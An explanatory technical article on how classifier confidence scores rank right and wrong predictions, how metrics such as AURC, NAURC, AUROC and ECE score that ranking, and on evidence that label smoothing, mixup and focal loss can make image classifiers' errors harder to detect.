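# Why label smoothing, mixup and focal loss can make a classifier's errors harder to detect

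## How a classifier's confidence ranks its predictions, and how the ranking is scored

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Error detection is the task of telling its wrong predictions from its right ones without knowing the true answers. Researchers also call this task misclassification detection, failure prediction or selective classification. The usual tool is a confidence score that comes with each prediction. If the wrong predictions mostly score below the right ones, a hospital, for example, can rely on the classifier for high-scoring scans and send the rest to a doctor.

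Three popular ways of training neural networks can make this task harder. Label smoothing softens the training labels, mixup trains on blends of two examples, and focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies correctly and confidently. Engineers adopted them because they improve accuracy or calibration (the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy). Since 2022, experiments have shown that the resulting networks are often worse than ordinarily trained ones at giving correct predictions higher confidence than wrong ones. The harm is large and well replicated for label smoothing, mixed for mixup and small for focal loss. Ranking is a separate property from accuracy and calibration, so a change in training can improve both of those and still make the ranking worse.

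### From logits to a confidence score

For each input, the network outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The network predicts the class with the largest logit, which is called the max logit. The probability of that class is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP.

If three classes have logits 4, 2 and 0, their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the MSP is 54.6/63.0, or about 0.87. Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the MSP, which depends only on the differences between them. The max logit and the MSP can therefore rank two inputs in opposite orders. Logits of 5, 4 and 4 have a larger max logit than the first set, but an MSP of only 0.58.

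The MSP became the default score after Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested it on images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. One of their networks had an error rate of about 5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its wrong predictions had an average MSP of 0.80, which is a very poor estimate of their chance of being right. The MSP was still useful for ranking predictions, because a randomly chosen right prediction had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time.

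A selective classifier answers when its confidence score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In practice, the operator uses labelled data held back from training to set a threshold that meets a requirement, such as at most 1% error among the answers, and then measures the resulting coverage.

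### Why the MSP should work: Chow's rule

The theoretical case for the MSP goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work. Suppose that a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention carries a penalty of c, between 0 and 1. If the predicted class is right with true probability P, the average penalty for answering is 1 − P. The classifier should therefore answer only when P is at least 1 − c, which is 90% when c = 0.1. If the softmax outputs equal the true class probabilities, P is the MSP, and no other score can do better.

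The costs of errors and rejections are often hard to state, so an operator may prefer to cap the selective risk and maximise coverage, or to set a minimum coverage and minimise the risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's, which is to rank inputs by their true probability of error and accept them from the lowest up to a cut-off. The three problems differ only in the cut-off and in how inputs exactly on it are handled, which may involve a random choice.

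The score therefore need not be a probability. Any score that ranks inputs by their true probability of error will work, because the operator can adjust the threshold to match. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, in which the score is the true probability of the predicted class raised to the thousandth power. A prediction with a 99% chance of being right then scores about 0.00004, which is far too low as a probability, but the order of the inputs is unchanged, so selective classification works just as well.

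The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the softmax equals the true class probabilities. Ordinary training pushes the softmax towards them by minimising cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The expected loss is lowest exactly when the network's probabilities are the true ones, but a real network trained on finite data falls short of that. A method that alters the labels or the loss may also change which probabilities minimise the expected loss. Whether these still rank the predictions in the same order depends on the details of the method.

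Even with a score that satisfies the condition, the classifier will accept some wrong predictions. If every input in a group has a true 0.9 chance of being classified correctly, one prediction in ten will be wrong, and the inputs contain no information about which. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) therefore separates this irreducible part of the shortfall from ranking error, which is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs at a given coverage.

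### The risk–coverage curve and the area under it

A classifier makes ten predictions, and eight are right. One confidence score gives 0.99 to every right prediction and 0.90 to every wrong one. Another gives 0.8 to all ten.

The risk–coverage curve shows the error rate among the accepted predictions as they are accepted one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. With the first score, the selective risk is zero up to 80% coverage, then 1/9 at 90% and 2/10 at 100%. The constant score provides no order, so the accepted predictions are a random draw and the expected selective risk is 0.2 at every coverage. Real networks fall between these two cases. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots the curve for a network on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes. The network's risk was about 0.29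 at full coverage and about 0.06 on the more confident half of its predictions.

The area under this curve, AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverages, and lower is better. For the ten predictions, it is 0.031 with the perfect ranking and 0.2 with the constant score. The 0.2 is the classifier's error rate, which is always the AURC of an uninformative score. A network can therefore improve its AURC by making fewer errors, without ranking them any better.

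Geifman and colleagues tried to remove this dependence by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking, which places every wrong prediction below every right one. For an error rate r on a large test set, that AURC is about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). The difference, called the excess AURC or E-AURC, is zero for a perfect ranking, but for other rankings it still varies with accuracy. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) showed this in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* with two classifiers that each gave all their predictions the same score, and so could not rank them. The E-AURC was 0.318 for the classifier with 20% accuracy and 0.178 for the one with 80% accuracy.

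In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) proposed dividing the E-AURC by the E-AURC of a random ranking at the same accuracy. The result, called normalised AURC or NAURC, is 0 for a perfect ranking, 1 for a random one and above 1 for one worse than random, whatever the accuracy.

All three measures penalise errors at the very top of the ranking disproportionately, which *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) treats as a flaw. An error in first place counts towards the selective risk at every coverage, and it weighs most at low coverage, where few predictions are accepted. Among ten predictions, an error in first place adds 0.293 to the AURC and an error in last place adds 0.01. Whether this is a flaw depends on the use. The heavy weight on top-ranked errors suits somebody who will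 accept only the most confident few per cent of predictions, because errors lower in the ranking don't affect them.

### Measures that leave accuracy out

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a confidence score separates right predictions from wrong ones. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of right predictions accepted (the true positive rate) against the share of wrong predictions accepted (the false positive rate). The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. The ten predictions, eight right and two wrong, form 8 × 2 = 16 such pairs. The first score orders all 16 correctly, so its AUROC is 1. The constant score ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the value expected from random scores.

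The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) is a single point on the same curve. It is the share of wrong predictions the classifier accepts when the confidence threshold is set to accept 95% of the correct ones.

AUROC and AURC can disagree. If the two errors among the ten predictions rank fifth and sixth by confidence, the AUROC is 0.5, and it is also 0.5 if they rank first and last. The AURC, however, rises from 0.149 to 0.303, because the second ranking has an error at the top. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, proved that for two models of equal accuracy, one has the better receiver operating characteristic curve throughout if and only if it has the better risk–coverage curve throughout. The theorem does not apply to this example because the curves cross.

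Networks trained by different methods usually differ in accuracy, and AUROC can be misleading when they do. If a network's least confident correct predictions became errors but kept the same confidence scores, its AUROC would rise, unless it was already perfect, even though the network had only got worse. Ding and colleagues constructed such a case. Galil and colleagues reply that it is artificial, because a network that changed its prediction would be unlikely to keep the same score, and that they did not see the effect in the real models they tested. The safest way to compare networks is to consider AUROC or NAURC together with accuracy, and to use AURC as a summary of both ranking and accuracy.

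In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a 110-layer network in the ordinary way on each of the two CIFAR sets and scored its MSP. Its accuracy was 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and 73.3% on CIFAR-100. The NAURC values in the table are derived from the paper's other figures.

| Measure | Perfect ranking | Random ranking | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Depends on accuracy as well as ranking? |
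|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r) | r | 0.0095 | 0.089 | Yes, strongly |
| E-AURC | 0 | r minus the perfect AURC | 0.0079 | 0.050 | Yes, though less |
| NAURC | 0 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.22 | No, its end points are the same at any accuracy |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 0.901 | 0.849 | No |
| FPR95 | 0% | 95% | 43% | 66% | No |

Between the two datasets, the AURC grows more than ninefold and the NAURC by about half. Most of the increase in AURC comes from the larger number of errors, and a smaller part from worse ranking. Although the AUROC figures are high, the FPR95 column shows that a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct predictions on CIFAR-10 also accepts more than 40% of the errors.

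### Calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence p, a share p of the predictions made with that confidence is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal-width bins, often fifteen, and group the predictions by confidence. The ECE is the average absolute gap between a bin's mean confidence and its accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions.

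For the ten predictions above, the constant score of 0.8 matches the accuracy of 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. Its AUROC is only 0.5 because it assigns right and wrong predictions the same value. The score that assigns 0.99 to the right predictions and 0.90 to the wrong ones is overconfident. The right predictions contribute a gap of 0.01 with weight 0.8, and the wrong ones a gap of 0.90 with weight 0.2, for an ECE of 0.188. Yet its AUROC is 1, because any threshold between 0.90 and 0.99 separates all the errors from the right predictions.

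Galil and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary models that predict stock prices. One is right 95% of the time and always has confidence 0.95. The other is right only 40% of the time, with confidence 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong. The first has an ECE of 0 and the second has an ECE of 0.4, but an investor who can abstain could avoid every mistake with the second by ignoring its predictions at 0.4. When abstaining is impossible, as for a forecaster who has to publish a chance of rain every day, ranking doesn't help and the user needs calibration.

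Calibration is also easier to repair after training than ranking. Replacing 0.99 with 1 and 0.90 with 0 makes the second score in the ten-prediction example perfectly calibrated without changing its order. Rabanser and Papernot point out that a recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot improve error detection, because the classifier still accepts the same inputs at each coverage. Such a recalibration therefore cannot make the constant score rank any prediction above another.

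Temperature scaling, the most common repair, is a partial exception. It divides all logits by one fitted constant, which preserves the order of each input's logits. But the MSP depends on all of an input's logits together, so the order of MSPs across inputs can change. Suppose there are ten classes. On one input, the max logit leads one rival by 1 and the other eight by so much that they barely affect the MSP, which is 0.73. On another input, it leads all nine rivals by 3, and the MSP is 0.69. Dividing the logits by 0.5 doubles every lead, which raises the MSPs to 0.88 and 0.98, so the second input now ranks first. Rabanser and Papernot consider the possible gain from such reordering real but limited.

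## What label smoothing, mixup and focal loss do, and why they were adopted, 2015 to 2020

Ordinary training uses a one-hot label for each example, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. If p is the softmax probability of the true class, the cross-entropy loss on the example is −ln p. This loss falls as p rises, but it reaches zero only at p = 1, which would require the true class's logit to exceed every other logit by an infinite amount. Training therefore keeps pushing the logits apart even on examples the network already classifies correctly. Label smoothing and mixup weaken this push by changing the labels, while focal loss weakens it by shrinking the loss on easy examples.

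### Label smoothing

Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, as one of several improvements to a Google image classifier called Inception. The method replaces the one-hot label y with a mixture of that label and a uniform distribution over all K classes:

y′ₖ = (1 − α) yₖ + α/K

The constant α sets the strength of the smoothing, and 0.1 is a common choice. The team worked on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. With K = 1000 and α = 0.1, the true class gets 0.9 + 0.0001 = 0.9001 and each of the other 999 classes gets 0.0001. Some later papers divide α among the wrong classes only, so that the true class gets exactly 0.9. The difference is negligible with 1,000 classes, but with two classes the true class gets 0.9 instead of 0.95.

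Under the smoothed label, too much confidence raises the loss. If the network spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes, the smoothed loss reaches its minimum of about 1.01 at p = 0.9001. It rises to about 2.07 at p = 0.999999, where the ordinary cross-entropy is almost zero. At the minimum, the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by ln(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) measures the gap between the largest logit and the average of the others on ImageNet's validation images. In the network trained with label smoothing, the gaps clustered around 9.1, with fewer extreme values than in the network trained without it.

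Szegedy and colleagues gave two reasons for keeping the correct class's logit only a finite amount above the others. A network that learns to put full probability on every training label may overfit, meaning that it fits the training set in ways that do not carry over to new images. A large lead is also slow to correct, because the gradient of the loss on any logit always lies between −1 and 1. They also explained that the smoothed label is the average result of replacing the original label, with probability α, by a class drawn at random.

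Label smoothing improved accuracy only slightly. It lowered Inception's ImageNet error from 23.1% to 22.8%, and its top-5 error (the share of images whose true class is not among the five most probable) from 6.3% to 6.1%. The next change in the same experiments, to the network's first layer, lowered the error by another 1.2 points. But label smoothing takes almost no work to add, and it soon spread beyond images. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) lists a speech recogniser whose word error rate fell from 8.9% to 7.0%, and a translation model whose BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 25.3 to 25.8. But the translation model's perplexity got worse, which means that it gave less probability to the correct next word.

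### Mixup

Mixup changes the inputs as well as the labels. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed drawing two training examples at random and blending them:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

With λ = 0.7, mixup blends a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog into an image whose every pixel is 70% cat and 30% dog, and labels it 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The network trains on these blends with the usual cross-entropy loss and is tested on ordinary photographs.

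Mixup draws the weight λ from a Beta(a, a) distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1. (Papers usually write α for a, but it is unrelated to the α of label smoothing.) At a = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. At a = 0.2, most values lie near 0 or 1, and about two thirds of the blends contain at least 90% of one image. As a approaches 0, mixup approaches ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues argued that large networks memorise their training examples and behave erratically between them. Mixup trains the network to shift its prediction steadily from one class to another as one image fades into another. To test the claim about memorisation, they replaced half of CIFAR-10's training labels with random ones. The network's error on correctly labelled test images was 44.6% after ordinary training and 12.7% after mixup with a = 32, a very strong setting.

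On clean data the gains were smaller but still larger than those of label smoothing. For ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, mixup lowered the ImageNet error from 23.5% to 23.3% in a run of 90 passes through the data, and from 23.6% to 22.1% in a run of 200. On CIFAR-100 it lowered the error of an 18-layer network from 25.6% to 21.1%. Mixup did not always help small networks. On a set of spoken commands, with a = 0.2, it raised the error of the small LeNet network from 10.3% to 11.3% but lowered that of the larger VGG-11 from 4.6% to 3.4%.

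Mixup also smooths labels to some extent. Each example is mixed with others drawn from the whole training set, so on average its label loses some weight to the other classes. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) describes this as a pull towards the average label and attributes part of mixup's benefit to it.

### Focal loss

Focal loss began in object detection, where a network has to find the objects in a picture as well as name them. The detector that Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) built in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* examined about 100,000 candidate locations in each image, and nearly all of them were background. Each background location was easy to classify and had a small loss, but together these small losses overwhelmed the few from real objects. The team's remedy was to multiply the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as p grows:

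FL(p) = −(1 − p)^γ ln p

With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. The value that worked best for Lin and colleagues was γ = 2, which has the following effect on an easy and a hard example:

| | Easy example, p = 0.9 | Hard example, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −ln p | 0.105 | 1.204 |
| Factor, (1 − p)² | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Focal loss | 0.00105 | 0.590 |

The hard example's loss is about 11 times the easy one's under cross-entropy and about 560 times under focal loss. If an image contains 1,000 easy background locations and one hard object, the background contributes 105 to the cross-entropy and the object contributes 1.2. Under focal loss, the contributions are 1.05 and 0.59, so the object substantially influences training.

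The work that introduced focal loss aimed to improve object detection and did not address calibration. On COCO, a standard detection benchmark, focal loss raised average precision to 34.0, from 31.1 with a cross-entropy loss that already gave objects and background different weights. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right.

### The case from calibration

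In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that modern networks tend to be overconfident. Label smoothing, mixup and focal loss all discourage very high probabilities on the training examples, so they were natural candidates for reducing overconfidence. Between 2019 and 2020, separate teams compared each method with ordinary cross-entropy training.

Müller and colleagues trained image classifiers and a translation model with and without label smoothing, and also applied temperature scaling to the networks trained without label smoothing. Label smoothing cut the ECE to between a sixth and a half of its value without smoothing. It hardly changed the accuracy of the image classifiers. With α = 0.1, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100 and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet. They found these results surprising because label smoothing also drew the training examples of each class into tight clusters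 inside the network.

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, tested mixup on several image and text datasets. In one experiment, they separated the effect of blending images from that of blending labels by giving each blended image the one-hot label of whichever original image had more weight. Models trained this way did not show the calibration benefit of full mixup, which suggests that the softened labels are important to that benefit.

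Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues made the case for focal loss in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020). They first trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way for 350 passes. After the 150th pass, its average cross-entropy on the test images began to rise, entirely because of the images it misclassified. The network was growing more confident in its wrong predictions. They argued that this happened partly because the network can always reduce its training loss by enlarging its weights, which scales up all the logits.

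Focal loss removes most of that incentive. For the weights of the last layer, Mukhoti and colleagues showed that the focal-loss gradient on an example equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

With γ = 3, this factor is about 1.13 at p = 0.2 and 0.004 at p = 0.9. The network therefore learns slightly faster than usual from examples it gets badly wrong, and almost stops learning from those it gets right with high confidence. They tested fixed values of γ and a schedule that used γ = 5 for examples with p below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest.

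The table shows selected results from the three papers. All figures except the settings are ECE in per cent, and a dash marks a comparison the paper does not give for that experiment.

| Source | Method and setting | Data and network | Cross-entropy | With the method | Cross-entropy plus temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 15.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
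| Müller and colleagues | Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Müller and colleagues | Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | English–German translation, Transformer | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Thulasidasan and colleagues | Mixup, a = 0.4 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 1.9 | – |
| Thulasidasan and colleagues | Mixup, a = 1 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 10.0 | – |
| Thulasidasan and colleagues | Mixup, a = 0.5 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 4.9 | 3.5 | – |
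| Mukhoti and colleagues | Focal loss, γ = 3 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.5 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | Focal loss, γ = 3 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | Focal loss, γ = 3 | Film-review sentences (SST), Tree-LSTM | 7.4 | 16.1 | 2.6 |

The results for mixup depend heavily on its strength. With a = 1, which Zhang and colleagues had used for their own CIFAR experiments, the CIFAR-10 network became underconfident and its ECE more than quadrupled, although its accuracy still rose from 95.1% to 96.0%. Label smoothing with α = 0.1 also raised this network's ECE, from 2.3% to 8.9%. This is probably because the network was only slightly overconfident to begin with, so softer labels made it underconfident. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports a later argument that the uncertainty in the blended inputs itself affects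 calibration, so mixup does not necessarily improve it.

Focal loss with γ = 3 lowered the ECE in ten of the eleven combinations of dataset and network that Mukhoti and colleagues tried. The exception was the film-review set in the last row of the table, where the ECE more than doubled. The classification error changed by at most 1.3 points in either direction on the image datasets, but rose from 26.7% to 29.3% on a set of newsgroup posts. So the argument for focal loss in classification rested much more on calibration than on accuracy.

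Temperature scaling considerably weakens the case for using label smoothing to improve calibration. It matched or beat label smoothing in all three of Müller and colleagues' experiments, and it requires no retraining. In all eleven combinations that Mukhoti and colleagues tested, the cross-entropy network with temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the label-smoothed network, whether or not they also scaled the latter. But focal loss with the two-level schedule and temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the scaled cross-entropy network every time, by 0.02 to 3.7 percentage points.

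### How the methods became defaults

Label smoothing and mixup spread more because they raised accuracy than because they improved calibration. Engineers who train image classifiers usually start from a published recipe, a list of settings such as the learning rate, the data augmentation and the form of the labels. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* presented an early recipe that combined both methods. Its improved ResNet-50 reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet with neither method, 78.3% with label smoothing and 79.2% with both, though the mixup run also lasted 200 passes through the data instead of 120. The two methods also raised the accuracy of two other networks, Inception-V3 and MobileNet, by smaller amounts.

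The paper also contains an early sign that the most accurate classifier is not necessarily the best for every later use. Label smoothing and mixup improved results when the trained networks were used as the starting point for an object detector, but worsened them when the networks were used for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The usual segmentation score, which measures overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 39.3 to 38.8 with label smoothing and to 38.0 with mixup. A tentative explanation in the paper is that soft labels blur the information about individual pixels.

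Later networks used the same settings. *ResNeSt* (2020), a variant of ResNet, lists label smoothing and mixup in its training strategy. *EfficientNet* (2019), which introduced a widely used family of compact Google networks, is less explicit. It lists the optimiser, learning rate, augmentation and dropout rates, but not label smoothing. Its successor, *EfficientNetV2* (2021), states that its ImageNet settings largely follow those of *EfficientNet*.

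Xia and colleagues found label smoothing in the released training code of both. They write that it is so common on ImageNet that researchers often use it by default without mentioning it. They also found it in the code for DeiT and Swin, two transformer image classifiers, and for ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. It is also in the training scripts of torchvision, PyTorch's vision library, from which many people download pretrained classifiers. Someone who downloads such a classifier may therefore be using a network trained with label smoothing without having chosen it, and the paper may not mention it.

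Focal loss instead came into use through object detection and calibration research. Label smoothing is still used for both of its original purposes. In 2025, Xia and colleagues noted that many recent training recipes include it, and *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) studies it as a way to reduce overconfidence in language models.

### The expectation that calibration would help to catch errors

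Several of these researchers had error detection in mind when they worked on calibration. Thulasidasan and colleagues begin by saying that classifiers used in medicine, driving and the law should indicate when they are likely to be wrong, so that a human or a more expensive system can take over. They end by suggesting that engineers combine mixup with classifiers that can reject an input. Mukhoti and colleagues expected better calibrated networks to make it possible to alert users to untrustworthy predictions.

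Both teams measured how well confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a network on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, then tested it on images from other classes and on random noise. Mixup raised the AUROC for recognising the other classes from 0.81 to 0.83, and for recognising noise from 0.73 to 0.96. Mukhoti and colleagues found improvements with focal loss in similar tests, which used photographs of house numbers and corrupted images. These results were encouraging, but they do not show whether a network gives lower confidence to its own mistakes on ordinary test images.

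The definition of calibration does not imply that errors get low confidence, as the constant score in the ten-prediction example shows, but Mukhoti and colleagues wrote that a perfectly calibrated model "should have low confidence whenever it misclassifies". Their experiments made this idea plausible, because an ordinary network became overconfident specifically on the images it misclassified, and focal loss reduced that effect. A training method that lowers confidence mainly on errors should move them down the confidence ranking. The resulting view was that a user with a well-calibrated classifier should be able to filter out its errors by discarding low-confidence predictions, which *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes as common wisdom in the field.

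## The 2022 finding that better calibrated classifiers can detect their errors less well

Zhu and colleagues tested this common wisdom in a study presented at the 2022 European Conference on Computer Vision. They trained the same image classifiers with ordinary cross-entropy and with several methods that improve calibration, then measured how well the MSP separated each network's right predictions from its wrong ones. The calibration methods reduced overconfidence, but for most of the networks trained with them, the MSP separated right from wrong less well than it did for the cross-entropy baseline. Label smoothing usually had the worst effect.

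The main experiments used ResNet110, WideResNet, DenseNet and the more recent ConvMixer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A supplement added two compact networks, MobileNet-v2 and EfficientNet. Zhu and colleagues trained each network three times with each method and averaged the results. They chose mild settings that earlier work had found good for calibration (a strength of 0.05 for label smoothing, a = 0.2 for mixup and γ = 3 for focal loss), so the harm they found is not a product of extreme settings.

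### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows the results for ResNet110. AURC and E-AURC are in thousandths, the other figures are percentages, and the number after ± is the standard deviation over the three runs. Label smoothing also lowered the ECE, but the paper gives that result only as a curve, so the table has a dash.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | AURC | E-AURC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy baseline | 4.14 | 90.76 ± 0.60 | 9.94 ± 1.29 | 7.94 | 45.01 |
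| Mixup | 2.97 | 86.93 ± 0.98 | 15.05 ± 0.09 | 13.31 | 41.18 |
| Label smoothing | – | 81.89 ± 1.64 | 24.50 ± 2.73 | 22.57 | 44.76 |
| Focal loss | 1.60 | 90.70 ± 0.69 | 10.70 ± 1.32 | 8.30 | 45.85 |

With label smoothing, a randomly chosen error gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen correct prediction 18% of the time, compared with 9% for the baseline. AURC, the average selective risk over all coverages, rises from 1.0% to 2.5%. The AURC and E-AURC figures together imply that both networks classify about 94% of the test images correctly, so accuracy does not explain the difference. Mixup worsens error detection roughly half as much. Focal loss and the baseline differ in AUROC by 0.06 points, far less than the variation between runs.

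On four of the other five networks, label smoothing also lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 the most, followed by mixup and then focal loss. The exception was EfficientNet, where label smoothing still lowered it the most, but focal loss lowered it by 1.0 points and mixup by only 0.1. Across all six networks, the AUROC fell by 2.5 to 8.9 points with label smoothing, 0.1 to 3.8 with mixup and 0.1 to 1.4 with focal loss. Zhu and colleagues also tested a penalty on large logits and a method that encourages similar predictions for images of the same class. Both lowered the AUROC on all four main networks, so the problem extends beyond the three best-known methods.

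The size of the improvement in calibration poorly predicts how much error detection suffers. Focal loss lowered ResNet110's ECE more than mixup did, but barely changed how well confidence ranked correct predictions above errors. On DenseNet, mixup reduced the ECE from 2.96% to 1.39% and focal loss reduced it to 1.36%, but the AUROC fell by 1.7 points with mixup and by 0.6 with focal loss. Zhu and colleagues observed that correct predictions had lost confidence and overlapped more with the errors, and suggested that the methods erase information about which images are hard.

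### CIFAR-100, ImageNet and the 2024 extension

For an extended study published in 2024, Zhu and colleagues retrained the CIFAR networks with a slightly different learning-rate schedule. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for the three networks common to both studies, with the 2022 figure first.

| Data and network | Baseline | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.76 / 90.13 | 86.93 / 86.21 | 81.89 / 81.41 | 90.70 / 90.66 |
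| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.24 / 93.14 | 91.18 / 90.79 | 85.30 / 83.59 | 91.86 / 92.20 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 92.87 / 93.14 | 91.17 / 89.87 | 84.45 / 82.79 | 92.31 / 92.74 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 85.00 / 84.91 | 84.03 / 84.60 | 82.85 / 82.40 | 84.22 / 84.63 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 87.75 / 88.50 | 87.47 / 87.61 | 86.76 / 86.82 | 86.89 / 87.70 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.46 / 86.20 | 86.26 / 86.09 | 85.32 / 85.47 | 85.62 / 86.07 |

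Label smoothing is the worst of the three methods in every row and in both studies, but its effect depends strongly on the dataset. It lowers AUROC by 8 to 10 points on CIFAR-10 and by only 0.7 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-100. It also more than doubles AURC on CIFAR-10 for all three networks, but raises it by only 8% to 24% on CIFAR-100.

The 2024 study also gives the networks' accuracies, which make it possible to calculate the NAURC, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. On CIFAR-10, the three baselines score between 0.08 and 0.14, compared with 0.36 to 0.41 with label smoothing, 0.15 to 0.29 with mixup and 0.09 to 0.13 with focal loss. On CIFAR-100, the ranges are much closer together, at 0.16 to 0.22 for the baselines, 0.21 to 0.32 with label smoothing, 0.19 to 0.25 with mixup and 0.17 to 0.22 with focal loss.

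Some networks do not fit the usual order of the methods. For MobileNet-v2 on CIFAR-100, focal loss did the most harm, lowering the AUROC from 85.96% to 84.31%. Label smoothing lowered it to 84.98% and mixup to 85.60%. The order is clearest on CIFAR-10 and less certain elsewhere.

For a larger test, Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the baselines were 70.2% and 76.1% accurate. The calibration methods again made error detection worse. On Tiny-ImageNet, the baseline had the highest AUROC for both networks.

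### Where in the ranking the damage lies

In the 2022 study, FPR95 often improved while AUROC got worse. Mixup lowered the AUROC of all six networks on CIFAR-10 but also lowered the FPR95 of five of them. Label smoothing lowered the FPR95 in six of the twelve combinations of network and dataset.

This can happen because FPR95 measures the share of errors that pass one lenient threshold, set to accept 95% of correct predictions, but not how highly those errors rank. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, 45.0% of the errors pass with the baseline and 44.8% with label smoothing. The threshold accepts about 92% of each network's predictions, and about 3% of those are wrong. Someone who abstains only on the least confident 8% of images would notice no difference between the networks.

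Above the threshold, the two networks differ a great deal. The baseline's AUROC of 90.76% means that an error outranks 9.2% of the right predictions on average. Errors below the threshold can each outrank at most 5% of them, so the errors above it must account for most of the average. The same calculation for each method gives a range for how many right predictions the average error above the threshold outranks:

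- 14% to 21% with the baseline
- 25% to 32% with mixup
- 34% to 40% with label smoothing

So label smoothing hardly changes how many errors pass a lenient threshold, but the errors that pass rank much higher. AURC gives high-ranking errors the most weight, which is why E-AURC nearly triples while the shortfall in AUROC only doubles.

Label smoothing therefore mainly hurts users who want a low error rate and are willing to abstain often, because rejecting more predictions reduces their error rate less than it would with the baseline. The baseline's selective risk drops from about 3% at 92% coverage to an average of less than 1% over all lower coverages. With label smoothing, it drops from the same 3% only to an average of more than 2%.

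*OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) provides further evidence that mixup makes errors harder to detect. It plots accuracy against the share of predictions rejected, and the curves for mixup and the baseline cross. The mixup network is more accurate when no predictions are rejected, but the baseline becomes the more accurate of the two as both reject more.

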